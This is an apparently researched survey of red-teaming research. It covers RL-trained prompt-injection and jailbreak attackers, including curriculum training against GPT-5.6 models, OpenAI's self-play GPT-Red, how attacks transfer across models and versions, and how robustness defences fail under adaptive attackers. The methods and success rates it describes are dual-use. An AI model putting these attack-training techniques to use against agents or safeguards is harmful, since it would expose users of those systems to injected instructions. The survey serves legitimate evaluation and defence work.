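Yin and colleagues ran into the cold-start problem with GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI released in July 2026. Sol is the flagship, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The experiments test prompt injection, not jailbreaks, on a benchmark called AgentDyn. In each of its 560 test cases, an agent doing an ordinary job for a user reads text that the attacker has planted. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The cases cover GitHub work, daily life and shopping. The attacker is a four-billion-parameter model trained only on the 180 GitHub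 cases.

After training directly against Luna or Terra, the attacker scored 0% on both models, even with ten tries per case. A rival method, which trains against an undefended model and the strong target at the same time, also scored 0% on both.

The researchers then trained the attacker on a curriculum, starting with weaker OpenAI models before moving to GPT-5.6. The results depended heavily on which weaker model came first. After training on one small, older model and then on Luna, the attacker reached an ASR@10 of 87.5% on Luna. When training started on a different small, older model, it reached 1.4%, even though it had learned to beat that model too. So learning to beat a weak model doesn't guarantee that an attacker will transfer to a strong one.

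On Terra, a little initial transfer was enough for further training to work. Before each round of training on Terra, Yin and colleagues froze the attacker and tried it on Terra ten times per GitHub case. The attacker that had trained only on the small, older model failed all 1,800 times, and after training on Terra it reached an ASR@10 of only 1.6%. The attacker that had also trained on Luna started with an ASR@1 of 1.9% and an ASR@10 of 6.1%. After training on Terra, it reached an ASR@10 of 45.0% on the full benchmark.

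The starting ASR@1 of 1.9% means about 34 successes in 1,800 attempts, and the ASR@10 of 6.1% means that they all fell within about 11 of the 180 cases. In those 11 cases the attacker succeeded roughly three times in ten, so nearly every group of 16 attempts would have been informative. It had no successes in the other 169. Some success in about one case out of sixteen was evidently enough to start training, and the attacker later succeeded on many of the cases where it had initially failed every time.

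Yin and colleagues point out that the success rate could have been above zero even though all 1,800 attempts failed. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, it could have been as high as about 0.17%. At that rate, fewer than 3% of groups of 16 attempts would be informative.

After finishing its training on Terra, the attacker also did better on Luna. Its ASR@10 rose from 87.5% to 93.8%, and its ASR@1 from 66.3% to 69.6%. So training on the harder model did not make it less effective against the easier one, although some of the gain may come from training for longer.

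### The same attacker on unfamiliar models

Yin and colleagues next froze the Terra-trained attacker and used it against models not used in its training. The table shows its percentage success rates on AgentDyn.

| Target | ASR@1, all cases | ASR@10, all cases | ASR@10, GitHub | ASR@10, daily life | ASR@10, shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 | 97.0 | 94.4 |
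| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4 | 47.3 | 80.0 | 47.0 | 15.0 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2 | 35.5 | 46.7 | 35.5 | 25.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7 | 22.3 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6 | 21.8 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9 | 7.3 | 16.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The untrained attacker scored 0.2% on Muse-Spark-1.2 with ten tries and zero on DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna, GLM and Gemini. Nearly all of the trained attacker's success on these five models therefore comes from training on other models. These results are clearer evidence of transfer than those on small open models, where an untrained attacker already does fairly well.

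Transfer varies widely between models. The attacker succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash in almost every case, more often than against the model it had just trained on. It succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in about a fifth of cases. All its training targets came from OpenAI, yet it did worse on OpenAI's Sol than on any of the models from other companies, so being related to the training targets doesn't make a model easy to attack.

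Much of the attacker's success on GPT-6-Luna came from GitHub tasks, the kind it trained on. It succeeded in 80% of the GitHub cases but only 15% of the shopping cases. On Terra, its main training target, it succeeded in 58.3% of the GitHub cases and 31.7% of the shopping cases. The drop on unfamiliar tasks was much larger on GPT-6-Luna, where the model was unfamiliar too. The overall success rate of 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna is therefore an average of very good transfer on GitHub tasks and poor transfer on shopping tasks.

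Yin and colleagues also tested trained attackers on AgentDojo, an injection benchmark with 629 cases in other settings. Against Luna, the ASR@10 of the attacker whose training ended on Luna fell from 87.5% to 72.5%. Against Terra, the Terra-trained attacker fell from 45.0% to 29.9%. The untrained attacker scored zero. Only the benchmark changed in these comparisons, and the Luna attacker kept about 83% of its success and the Terra attacker about 66%.

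Newer models weren't consistently harder to jailbreak. GPT-6-Luna comes from a later generation than GPT-5.6-Sol, yet the attacker succeeded against it more than six times as often with ten tries per case. It even did slightly better on GPT-6-Luna than on Terra, which it had trained against. Success fell from 93.8% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna, but the attacker had also trained against GPT-5.6-Luna. Part of the drop may reflect a more robust model and part the loss of that advantage. There is no result for an attacker that had trained against neither Luna model.

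Four of the six targets have names that their developers give to smaller, faster models, so the table gives less evidence about flagships. The one OpenAI flagship in it, GPT-5.6-Sol, was the hardest to attack by a wide margin. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against it. They note that the attacker's scores on Sol are low but above zero, and that on the GitHub cases they are higher than the starting scores on Terra, where training succeeded. Training on Sol might well work too, but these results don't show how much it would raise the scores.

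### From one version to the next

Companies update their models often, so an attacker might be out of date within weeks. Yin and colleagues tested this with Meta's Muse-Spark. In September 2026 Meta released version 1.3 and reported that it resisted prompt injection better. Without any further training, the researchers tried both the Terra-trained attacker and the one they had gone on to train against version 1.2 on the new version.

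| Attacker | On Muse-Spark-1.2, ASR@1 / ASR@10 | On Muse-Spark-1.3, ASR@1 / ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Terra | 14.2 / 35.5 | 6.7 / 22.0 |
| Trained on Terra, then on Muse-Spark-1.2 | 61.9 / 82.3 | 45.4 / 73.9 |

Both attackers did worse on version 1.3, which fits Meta's claim. But the attacker that had trained on version 1.2 kept most of its advantage. The extra training raised ASR@10 by 46.8 points on version 1.2 and by 51.9 points on version 1.3, where the attacker had never trained. It raised ASR@1 by 47.7 points on version 1.2 and by 38.7 points on version 1.3.

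Most of what the attacker had learned about version 1.2 therefore still applied to version 1.3. A developer could use an attacker trained on the current version to estimate a new version's weaknesses. Someone with bad intentions would benefit just as much, because their attacker would still mostly work after an update. This evidence comes from one pair of neighbouring versions from one company, though, and a larger update or one aimed at this particular attacker might weaken it more.

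### GPT-Red and its changing targets

To address the cold-start problem, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and defenders improve together, instead of moving an attacker through a series of fixed models. In each round, one defender gets a task, and GPT-Red gets a goal and a place to insert its attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Training then updates both models' weights.

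GPT-Red probably has something to learn from at each stage, because the defenders start with weaknesses and lose them gradually. In one of the smaller self-play runs, the attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another.

An attacker trained in this way could become fitted to its latest opponent and lose its ability to beat earlier ones. To check, the researchers saved attackers and defenders at different points in a training run and tested them against one another. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, old and new, while early attackers did badly. That suggests a general gain in strength, although defenders saved from a single run are much more alike than models from different companies. When the researchers trained the attacker against a defender that didn't change, it became better against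 that defender but worse against others.

GPT-Red is far larger than the academic attackers. OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained GPT-Red against a range of its past models up to and including GPT-5.5. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly all of these models.

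Wallace and colleagues then collected attacks from the training run and replayed them on GPT models that the run had left out, including earlier models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. Because this transfer is from newer targets to older ones, a developer can infer that attacks found on a current model will probably also work on older models still in use, but not whether they will work on the next model.

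GPT-Red did badly against OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested indirect injections in scenarios copied from a public competition, and GPT-Red's success rate had fallen with each release since GPT-5.3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates on GPT-5.6 as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded only about 0.05% of the time on Sol.

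OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's own attacks, so these low figures measure how well that training protects against GPT-Red. They don't show that GPT-Red transfers badly. The steady fall since GPT-5.3 also doesn't show that newer models are naturally harder to attack, because OpenAI had trained each of those models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. The paper dates this practice from GPT-5.2, while the accompanying post by Wallace and colleagues dates it from GPT-5.3.

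The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole sets of tasks out of training, including everything to do with coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across these held-out tests. What it had learned partly carried over to attacks it hadn't seen, but GPT-Red's strongest attacks could still succeed far more often than 4% of the time. OpenAI had picked those attacks for their strength, so they aren't typical of what GPT-Red writes.

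### Why the success rates on GPT-5.6 differ so much

Two sets of results now exist for the same three models. Both concern indirect prompt injection, and at first sight they contradict each other.

| | GPT-Red | Attacker from Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.94% | 69.6% ASR@1, 93.8% ASR@10 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 3.32% | 18.3% ASR@1, 45.0% ASR@10 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.77% | 2.9% ASR@1, 7.3% ASR@10 |
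| Measure | Successes per query | Successes per attempt, and per case with ten attempts |
| Benchmark | OpenAI's copy of the competition scenarios | AgentDyn |
| Target's reasoning effort | Roughly high | Medium |
| Exposure | Target trained on this attacker's attacks | Attacker trained on Luna and Terra, but not Sol |

The choice of models can't explain the contradiction, because each study tested all three. Their order is also reversed, with Luna having the lowest success rate in OpenAI's tests and by far the highest in the academic ones.

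GPT-Red's success rate can be low even when it breaks many scenarios, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of queries to the defending model. If GPT-Red makes 30 queries in each of ten scenarios and succeeds ten times, its rate is 10 out of 300, or 3.3%. Those successes could all fall in one scenario or be spread over all ten, so the share of scenarios broken could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Drafts that GPT-Red sends only to see how the target reacts also count as failures. OpenAI did count scenarios when GPT-5.1 was the target, and GPT-Red broke 84% of them.

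ASR@10 is more lenient than OpenAI's measure. If ten independent attempts each had Terra's 3.32% chance, the attacker would succeed at least once in about 29% of cases, which is not far from 45.0%. The same calculation for Luna gives only 26%, far below 93.8%. ASR@1 is closer to OpenAI's measure, but the results still differ, at 18.3% against OpenAI's 3.32% on Terra and 69.6% against 2.94% on Luna.

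Reasoning effort, or how much a model thinks before it acts, matters very little here. On Terra, the academic attacker's ASR@1 was 19.4% at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high.

The attacker's measured success could depend heavily on the benchmark. Against Terra, the same attacker had an overall ASR@1 of 10.4% on AgentDojo and 18.3% on AgentDyn. Within AgentDojo, its ASR@1 ranged from 57.1% on messaging tasks in Slack to 3.4% on office tasks, and the lower rate is almost exactly OpenAI's figure for Terra. A benchmark of difficult scenarios could therefore explain the whole gap for Terra. This explanation looks less likely for Luna, because the Luna-trained attacker's lowest rate on any part of AgentDojo was still 32.6%.

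That leaves exposure, meaning whether the model was trained against the attacker, which is probably the largest factor for Luna. OpenAI finished GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 to resist it and then measured the result. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on the finished GPT-5.6, which had not been trained against that attacker. On targets where their attacker had not yet trained, its success rate was about as low as GPT-Red's. Its ASR@1 was 2.9% on Sol, and 1.9% on Terra's GitHub cases before it began training there.

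Those numbers may be similar partly by luck, because the tests are so different. Finding out would require training GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6, then running both attackers on the same benchmark with the same number of queries. The two results are compatible, because GPT-5.6 resists the attacker that helped to train it, while the attacker that succeeds against two of its three versions has since trained on them.

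Two experiments on "GPT-5.6-Luna" might also involve slightly different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT in August but left the July versions in its coding and work products. The update didn't include Terra, so it can't explain the gap on that model.

### Does newer mean harder?

OpenAI's fixed tests suggest steady progress. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of a set of known injections placed in search results and other tool output, GPT-5.2 resisted 56.8%, GPT-5.4 69.7% and GPT-5.6-Sol 91.0%. But a company can train for the kind of attack in its own tests, so an outside test that adapts to each model gives a better idea of whether progress is general.

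Mitra (2026), in *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, ran such a test on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The study concerns jailbreaks, but it uses evolutionary search instead of a trained attacker. The search starts with harmful requests from HarmBench, then repeatedly alters and recombines prompts, keeping the best one for each combination of technique and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times against each model, then replayed the prompts from each model generation on the other three.

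| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (billions of parameters) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| Success of prompts evolved against this model | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 was easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2, the model it replaced. The 23-point rise is statistically significant (p = 0.030), although Mitra did not correct for multiple comparisons. The 35-point fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is larger but is not statistically significant with only three runs per model.

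Replay gives similar results for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Prompts evolved against other Gemma generations succeeded 44–46% of the time on Gemma 3, and prompts evolved against earlier generations succeeded 14–18% of the time on Gemma 4. On Gemma 1, prompts evolved against later generations succeeded 49–52% of the time. Mitra concludes that Gemma 4's improvement is general, since it extends to prompts evolved against other models.

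The replay figures are weaker evidence about attacks than they look. Mitra also sent the HarmBench requests to each model with no attack, and they succeeded only 7 to 14 percentage points less often than the evolved prompts. On Gemma 3, this implies that plain requests succeeded between 55% and 62% of the time, compared with 44–46% for replayed prompts. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixtures of requests, but there is no sign that the replayed prompts did better than plain requests. The low replay rate on Gemma 4 may mostly show that it refuses more harmful requests of every kind.

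The choice of judge also makes the results less certain. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored all the answers. When Mitra had a larger Llama model check 52 of them, the two models' harmfulness labels agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The smaller model labeled every copyright answer in the sample harmful, while the larger one labeled only half of them harmful.

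The overall rates also hide large differences between types of harm. On Gemma 4, no prompt about chemical or biological weapons succeeded. For misinformation, the success rate rose from 29% on Gemma 2 to 99% on Gemma 3, then fell to 77% on Gemma 4. A new model can thus be much safer than its predecessors for one type of harm and less safe for another.

Why Gemma 3 did worse is unknown. It was the first Gemma to accept images as well as text, and Mitra suspects that this change disturbed its safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images. The cause could also be a different mix of training data, or Gemma 3 may be better at giving the detailed answers that a judge counts as harmful. The study can't separate these explanations because it tested only one model per generation, and each was larger than the last. It does show that a model's release date is a poor guide to how well an attack will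 work, and the results on GPT-6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Sol suggest the same for trained attackers.

### Jailbreaks on the newest models

For the strongest commercial models, there are far fewer public results on jailbreaks than on injection, and most come from the developers. OpenAI's results suggest that a model can get better at resisting injection without getting better at resisting jailbreaks. GPT-5.6-Sol resisted injection much better than earlier models, but it did only about as well as GPT-5.5 on a jailbreak test described in the GPT-5.6 card, in which attackers converse with the model and adapt to its responses. OpenAI was still revising this test and calls the results directional rather than definitive.

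GPT-Red's training may be part of the reason. Wallace and colleagues say that it was trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than on other injections. If so, it would have provided less material for training GPT-5.6 to resist those attacks. GPT-Red's very low success rates on GPT-5.6 do not measure how easy the model is to jailbreak.

OpenAI reports more progress with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in September 2026. In the same kind of per-query injection test, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% on GPT-5.6-Sol to 0.21% on Astra. As with GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker of the same kind.

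For jailbreaks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests, both on the model without the classifiers that also guard it in use. In one, a replay test, OpenAI sent Astra prompts that attackers such as GPT-Red had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models, on subjects that included biological and cybersecurity risks. Astra refused at high rates, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol refused less often. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison favours Astra, because the prompts were written to beat its predecessors. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so training on the same attackers' prompts does not fully explain Astra's resistance.

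The other test uses attackers that converse with Astra and adapt to its answers. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so the pass rate is 100% minus ASR@n. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and says they were quite different from the ones it trained on, so this is better evidence than GPT-Red's results that a newer model can resist unfamiliar attackers. But OpenAI describes them only as derived from its internal red-teaming exercises. They may be models trained by reinforcement learning, or models following instructions based on what human testers had found.

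## Why do some attackers transfer while others stay tied to one target?

Researchers have proposed that an attacker may transfer better because it trained on stronger targets, because it trained on more varied ones, because the new target resembles the old one, or because the attacker is more capable than the new target. Experiments on attackers trained by reinforcement learning mostly concern the choice of training targets. The main evidence on resemblance and capability comes from fixed prompts, attacks computed from a model's weights, and models prompted to attack without being trained to, so it may not apply to trained attackers.

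### Stronger training targets

Almost any approach works against a weak target, so training an attacker on one does little to push it beyond crude approaches. An attacker trained on a strong target is rewarded only for approaches that get past it, and if those also work on weaker models, the attacker will transfer well. That would explain why attackers trained on Llama-3.1-8B or gpt-oss-20b did almost as well on Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker trained there, while the Qwen-trained attacker did much worse on Llama and gpt-oss.

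This explanation assumes that whatever beats a hard model also beats every model that is no harder. Llama and gpt-oss are a counterexample. Both were about equally hard for the untrained attacker to beat, so an attacker trained on one should have done nearly as well against the other as an attacker trained against that model. In the experiments of He and colleagues, the transferred attackers got only half to two-thirds of the gain from direct training.

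Some attackers may fail to transfer partly because models refuse in different ways. He and colleagues found that when the target refused one of the attacker's first two messages, the attack could still recover against Qwen but rarely did against gpt-oss. An attacker trained on Qwen can therefore provoke a refusal and carry on, but the same habit makes most of its attacks on gpt-oss fail.

Successful attacks on the three models also differed in how often the attacker's messages were labelled unsafe. The researchers trained an ordinary GRPO attacker against each target, then had a safety classifier label the attacker's messages in successful conversations as safe, controversial or unsafe. It labelled 14% of first messages unsafe when the target was Qwen, 31% when it was Llama and 2% when it was gpt-oss. By the third message, the shares were 56%, 41% and 18%.

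Llama is much harder to attack than Qwen, yet successful attacks on Llama opened with an unsafe message more than twice as often. Training on Llama therefore does little to push an attacker toward the caution needed against gpt-oss. The percentages depend partly on each attacker's habits and partly on the target's limits. Still, they suggest that a single scale of difficulty can't predict transfer, and that training against a strong target can produce habits that are useful mainly against that target.

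What an attacker learns also depends on the reward. Penalizing refused messages made the Qwen-trained attacker much less successful against gpt-oss, even though it was still trained against Qwen. With the penalty, the attacker sent more openly harmful messages in the middle of the conversation, and its conversations shortened from an average of 3.18 messages to 2.89. This is surprising because the penalty was largest for early refusals, which might be expected to make the attacker more cautious. He and colleagues conclude that the penalty helped the attacker fit its approach to Qwen's particular limits, which differ from those of gpt-oss.

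### More varied training targets

An attacker that trains against one model gets no reward for variety. Once one approach wins more often than the others, training makes it more common and the others may disappear, which is called mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues observed this in preliminary self-play experiments for GPT-Red, which were mainly about prompt injection. With a single defender, the attacker often ended up repeating one narrow class of attack. Using many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses, especially when the defenders were highly robust to different types of attack.

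Suppose approach X succeeds 80% of the time against defender A and never against defender B, while approach Y succeeds 30% of the time against both. An attacker that trains only on A will learn to use X every time, and will then fail on B. If it trains equally on both, it averages 40% by always using X and 30% by always using Y. But if it first finds out which defender it faces, it can use X against A and Y against B, and average 55%. Training on both defenders therefore rewards an attacker for probing its target, while training on A alone does not.

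OpenAI's evidence that GPT-Red learned to probe is a replay experiment with nine frozen defenders, in which attacks found against one defender didn't always work on the others.

The probing attacker in the imaginary case transfers well but would do badly on replay. It uses X on defender A, and that prompt always fails when replayed on B, but the attacker itself would have switched to Y and succeeded 30% of the time. Conversely, an attacker that has collapsed onto one approach can't adapt at all, but it will do well on replay if that approach happens to work everywhere.

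But an attacker whose attacks fail on replay may still be unable to adapt to unfamiliar models. It could have learned a separate trick for each of the nine models and a way to recognise which one it was facing. Its attacks would then also fail on replay, and it might fail against a tenth model. To test whether it can adapt, researchers would have to freeze the attacker and let it write new attacks for a model outside the nine, which the replay experiment doesn't do.

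A test of the finished GPT-Red gives better evidence of a general skill. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model from which its training had started, ten held-out data-theft tasks against a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. Both could carry lessons from one attempt to the next. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Training had therefore added a skill that worked on unfamiliar tasks. The test is weaker evidence that the skill works on unfamiliar models, because GPT-5.4 mini may have been one of GPT-Red's training targets.

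Some of GPT-Red's attacks are also general. One strategy works reliably against a wide range of models, and another research group discovered it independently. In the smaller self-play runs, such attacks appeared only late in training, after the defenders had learned to resist simpler ones. The attacker seems to learn both weaknesses that many models share and weaknesses specific to particular models.

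### Defenders that change during training

A single defender can also provide variety if it changes. Wallace and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at different points in a self-play run on direct prompt injection, then tested them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender.

A late attacker could beat early defenders without being very general, because those defenders have had little robustness training. Its success against defenders from later in the run is better evidence that it generalizes.

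Attackers trained against a fixed defender did worse on held-out defenders than attackers trained against one that learned during training, and they were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. Wallace and colleagues mention this comparison without publishing the data, so the size of the effect is unknown. The cause is also unclear, because a defender that learns becomes both harder to beat and more varied, and either change could have helped the attacker generalise.

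### Similar models

If two models process text in similar ways, a prompt that jailbreaks one should be more likely to jailbreak the other. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on 20 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 fixed prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. They didn't use attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

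A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). The researchers define a jailbreak's strength as its average score over the ten answers and its success as its highest score. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.09 but a success of 0.9.

To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one, a list of numbers computed by one of the model's layers. For each prompt, they then found its 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts with the closest representations in that model. The similarity score is the number of neighbour links that two models share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the score is 50/150, or one third.

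The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. This relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Some dissimilar pairs also showed good transfer by this measure, so high similarity isn't necessary for this kind of transfer. It may be enough, though, since none of the very similar pairs showed poor transfer.

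A prompt's strength on the source model can be a good predictor of whether it will work on the target even if few prompts do. The measure of prediction used here, AUROC, is the chance that a random prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source model than a random prompt that fails. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two models could agree perfectly on which prompts are best even if half the prompts worked on one and only one in a hundred worked on the other. The researchers picked the layer that predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

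The correlation could have another cause, such as shared safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made some models more similar and checked whether transfer improved. In three pairs from different families, they fine-tuned the source model to imitate only the target's answers to harmless instructions. Similarity rose in all three pairs, with the largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, when Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B. Jailbreaks that were strong on the source then had higher average success on the target.

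The source model had become a better predictor of which fixed prompts would work on the target. The prompts themselves had not become more effective, since neither they nor the target had changed. The researchers also used the source model's weights to generate new attacks, and attacks generated on the imitating version transferred better than those generated on the original. This is better evidence that similarity helps an attack transfer, but fine-tuning may have changed more than similarity. A source model fine-tuned to imitate an unrelated model would have been a useful control.

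Similarity between models can't fully explain how well trained attackers transfer, because it is the same in both directions while transfer often isn't. TRACE attackers, for example, transferred far better from Llama to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama. The new target's robustness must also matter. Three of the four targets in the *TROJail* experiments were among the 20 models that Angell and colleagues compared, so researchers could check whether similarity explains any of the variation left after accounting for robustness.

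### Text attacks and representation attacks

How similar two models have to be for an attack to transfer between them depends on the form of the attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks that change a model's input, such as its text, can transfer, while attacks that directly change its internal representations generally can't unless the two models' representations line up. Their experiments used attacks optimised with the model's weights, not attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

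They prove the point for two simple networks that always give the same output. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and outputs

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where w is a list of H weights. The second replaces φ(x) with Q⁻¹φ(x) and w with Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel out, so both networks compute the same function. Any change to the input then has the same effect on both.

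But adding δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. For example, if w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, then Qδ is (0, 1), so the first output rises by 1 and the second doesn't change.

If the rotation is random and δ is chosen to do the most damage to the first network, δ is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Ignoring direction, its average effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first, where H is the number of values in the representation. When H is 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

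Real language models behaved much as the theory predicts. Gupta and colleagues attacked eight of them with soft prompts, lists of learned numbers fed into a model in place of words. The soft prompts rarely increased harmful output on other models, though their results varied a good deal even on the models they were optimised against. By contrast, soft prompts transferred consistently among 13 closely related versions of one Llama model. The average cosine similarity between representations, where 1 means the same direction, was above 0.9 for these versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

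This kind of similarity is stricter than the one Angell and colleagues measured. Rotating all of a model's representations leaves each prompt's nearest neighbours unchanged, so it doesn't affect Angell and colleagues' similarity score. But in the simple networks, a random rotation is enough to stop a representation attack from transferring.

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning write their attacks as text, a kind of attack that can transfer. This may help explain why every TRACE attacker did better than an untrained one on every unfamiliar model, but not why some did much better than others, since they all wrote text. Gupta and colleagues' text attacks also varied widely in how well they transferred. They optimised each attack against two of 16 models that accept both text and images, then tried it on the other 14. The same attack could succeed every time on one of these models and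 never on another. Attacks seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model, which again suggests that similarity matters.

### Relative capability

An attacker may also fail on a new target because the target is more capable than the attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) examined this in more than 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. The attackers were language models instructed to follow one of four published jailbreak methods. The researchers had removed the attackers' safety training so that they wouldn't refuse to attack, but hadn't used reinforcement learning to train them to attack.

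They measured capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and the researchers used the success rate of the best method for each pair of attacker and target. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. The highest success rate against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, then quickly once the target's score was higher.

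For each target, the researchers converted success rates and MMLU-Pro scores to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fitted a straight line relating success to the capability gap. In percentages, the line is an S-shaped curve, so a change in the gap affects the success rate most when that rate is near 50%. A change that raises success from 50% to 73% would raise it from 95% to 98%. The curve for Qwen2.5 targets also closely matched results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI.

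Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their capability scores predicted. The researchers left them out when fitting the trend for target robustness, which accounts for 83% of the variation among the other models. These exceptions show that strong safety training can outweigh capability. The study can't fully separate the effects of the two, because companies may have given their more capable models better safety training.

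Capability can't explain why some TROJail and TRACE attackers transferred better than others, because they all started as the same three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training with TRACE more than tripled this model's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B without making it any bigger. GPT-Red also did better than GPT-5.5 on the harder data-theft tasks, although it started from the same weights.

An MMLU-Pro score may therefore predict reasonably well how effective a model is as an attacker, but only until the model is trained to attack. Among the attackers without this training, scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than scores in science and technology. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasive ability is part of the reason.

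### What the experiments leave unseparated

Most of these studies changed several things at once, or changed one thing that could have worked in several ways.

| Study | Trained by reinforcement learning? | Type of attack | Main comparison | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes | Jailbreak | Different training targets | Refusal penalty, refusal habits |
| Wallace and colleagues | Yes | Mainly prompt injection | One or many defenders, fixed or changing | Difficulty of the defenders |
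| Angell and colleagues | No | Jailbreak | More or less similar models | Other effects of fine-tuning |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | Jailbreak (language models) | Text or representation attacks | Unstable soft prompts |
| Panfilov and colleagues | No | Jailbreak | Larger or smaller capability gaps | Amount of safety training |

No controlled experiment covered here separates the effect of the training targets' strength from the effect of their variety. That would require at least four groups of attackers: one trained against a single weak model, one against several weak models, one against a single strong model and one against several strong models. All four groups would need the same starting model, reward and number of training attempts. Researchers would then freeze the attackers and test them on models that none of them had trained against.

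To test similarity as well, researchers would need unseen models that are about equally robust but differ in how much they resemble the training targets. They could test capability by repeating the experiment with a larger starting model. Each group would also need several training runs, because one change to the reward moved TRACE's transfer rate by 25 percentage points, and a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

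## Does training a model to resist attacks stop a trained attacker?

Robustness training, which trains the target model to resist attacks, sometimes stops an attacker that learned on other models. It usually fails once the attacker trains on the defended model, so the results depend on how researchers test the defence.

A defence that passes a frozen test can still fail an adaptive one. A frozen test uses an attacker trained elsewhere, as in the transfer experiments above, while an adaptive test first trains the attacker on the defended model.

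SecAlign is a defence that trains a model to resist prompt injection. Its training examples pair a user's instruction with a second instruction planted in outside text, and the model learns to favour answers that follow the user over answers that follow the planted instruction. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one attacker on the undefended Llama-3.3-70B. It succeeded 99% of the time against that model and 4% of the time against the SecAlign version. An attacker trained on the SecAlign version succeeded against it 82% of the time, so testing with only the first attacker would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

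### Attackers trained on the defence

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive reinforcement-learning attacks against four of the twelve defences they tested. Two of the four are meant to stop jailbreaks. One of these, Circuit Breakers, trains a model so that its internal representations are disrupted when it starts a harmful answer, which should prevent it from finishing. The trained attacker succeeded against Circuit Breakers on 100% of the HarmBench requests.

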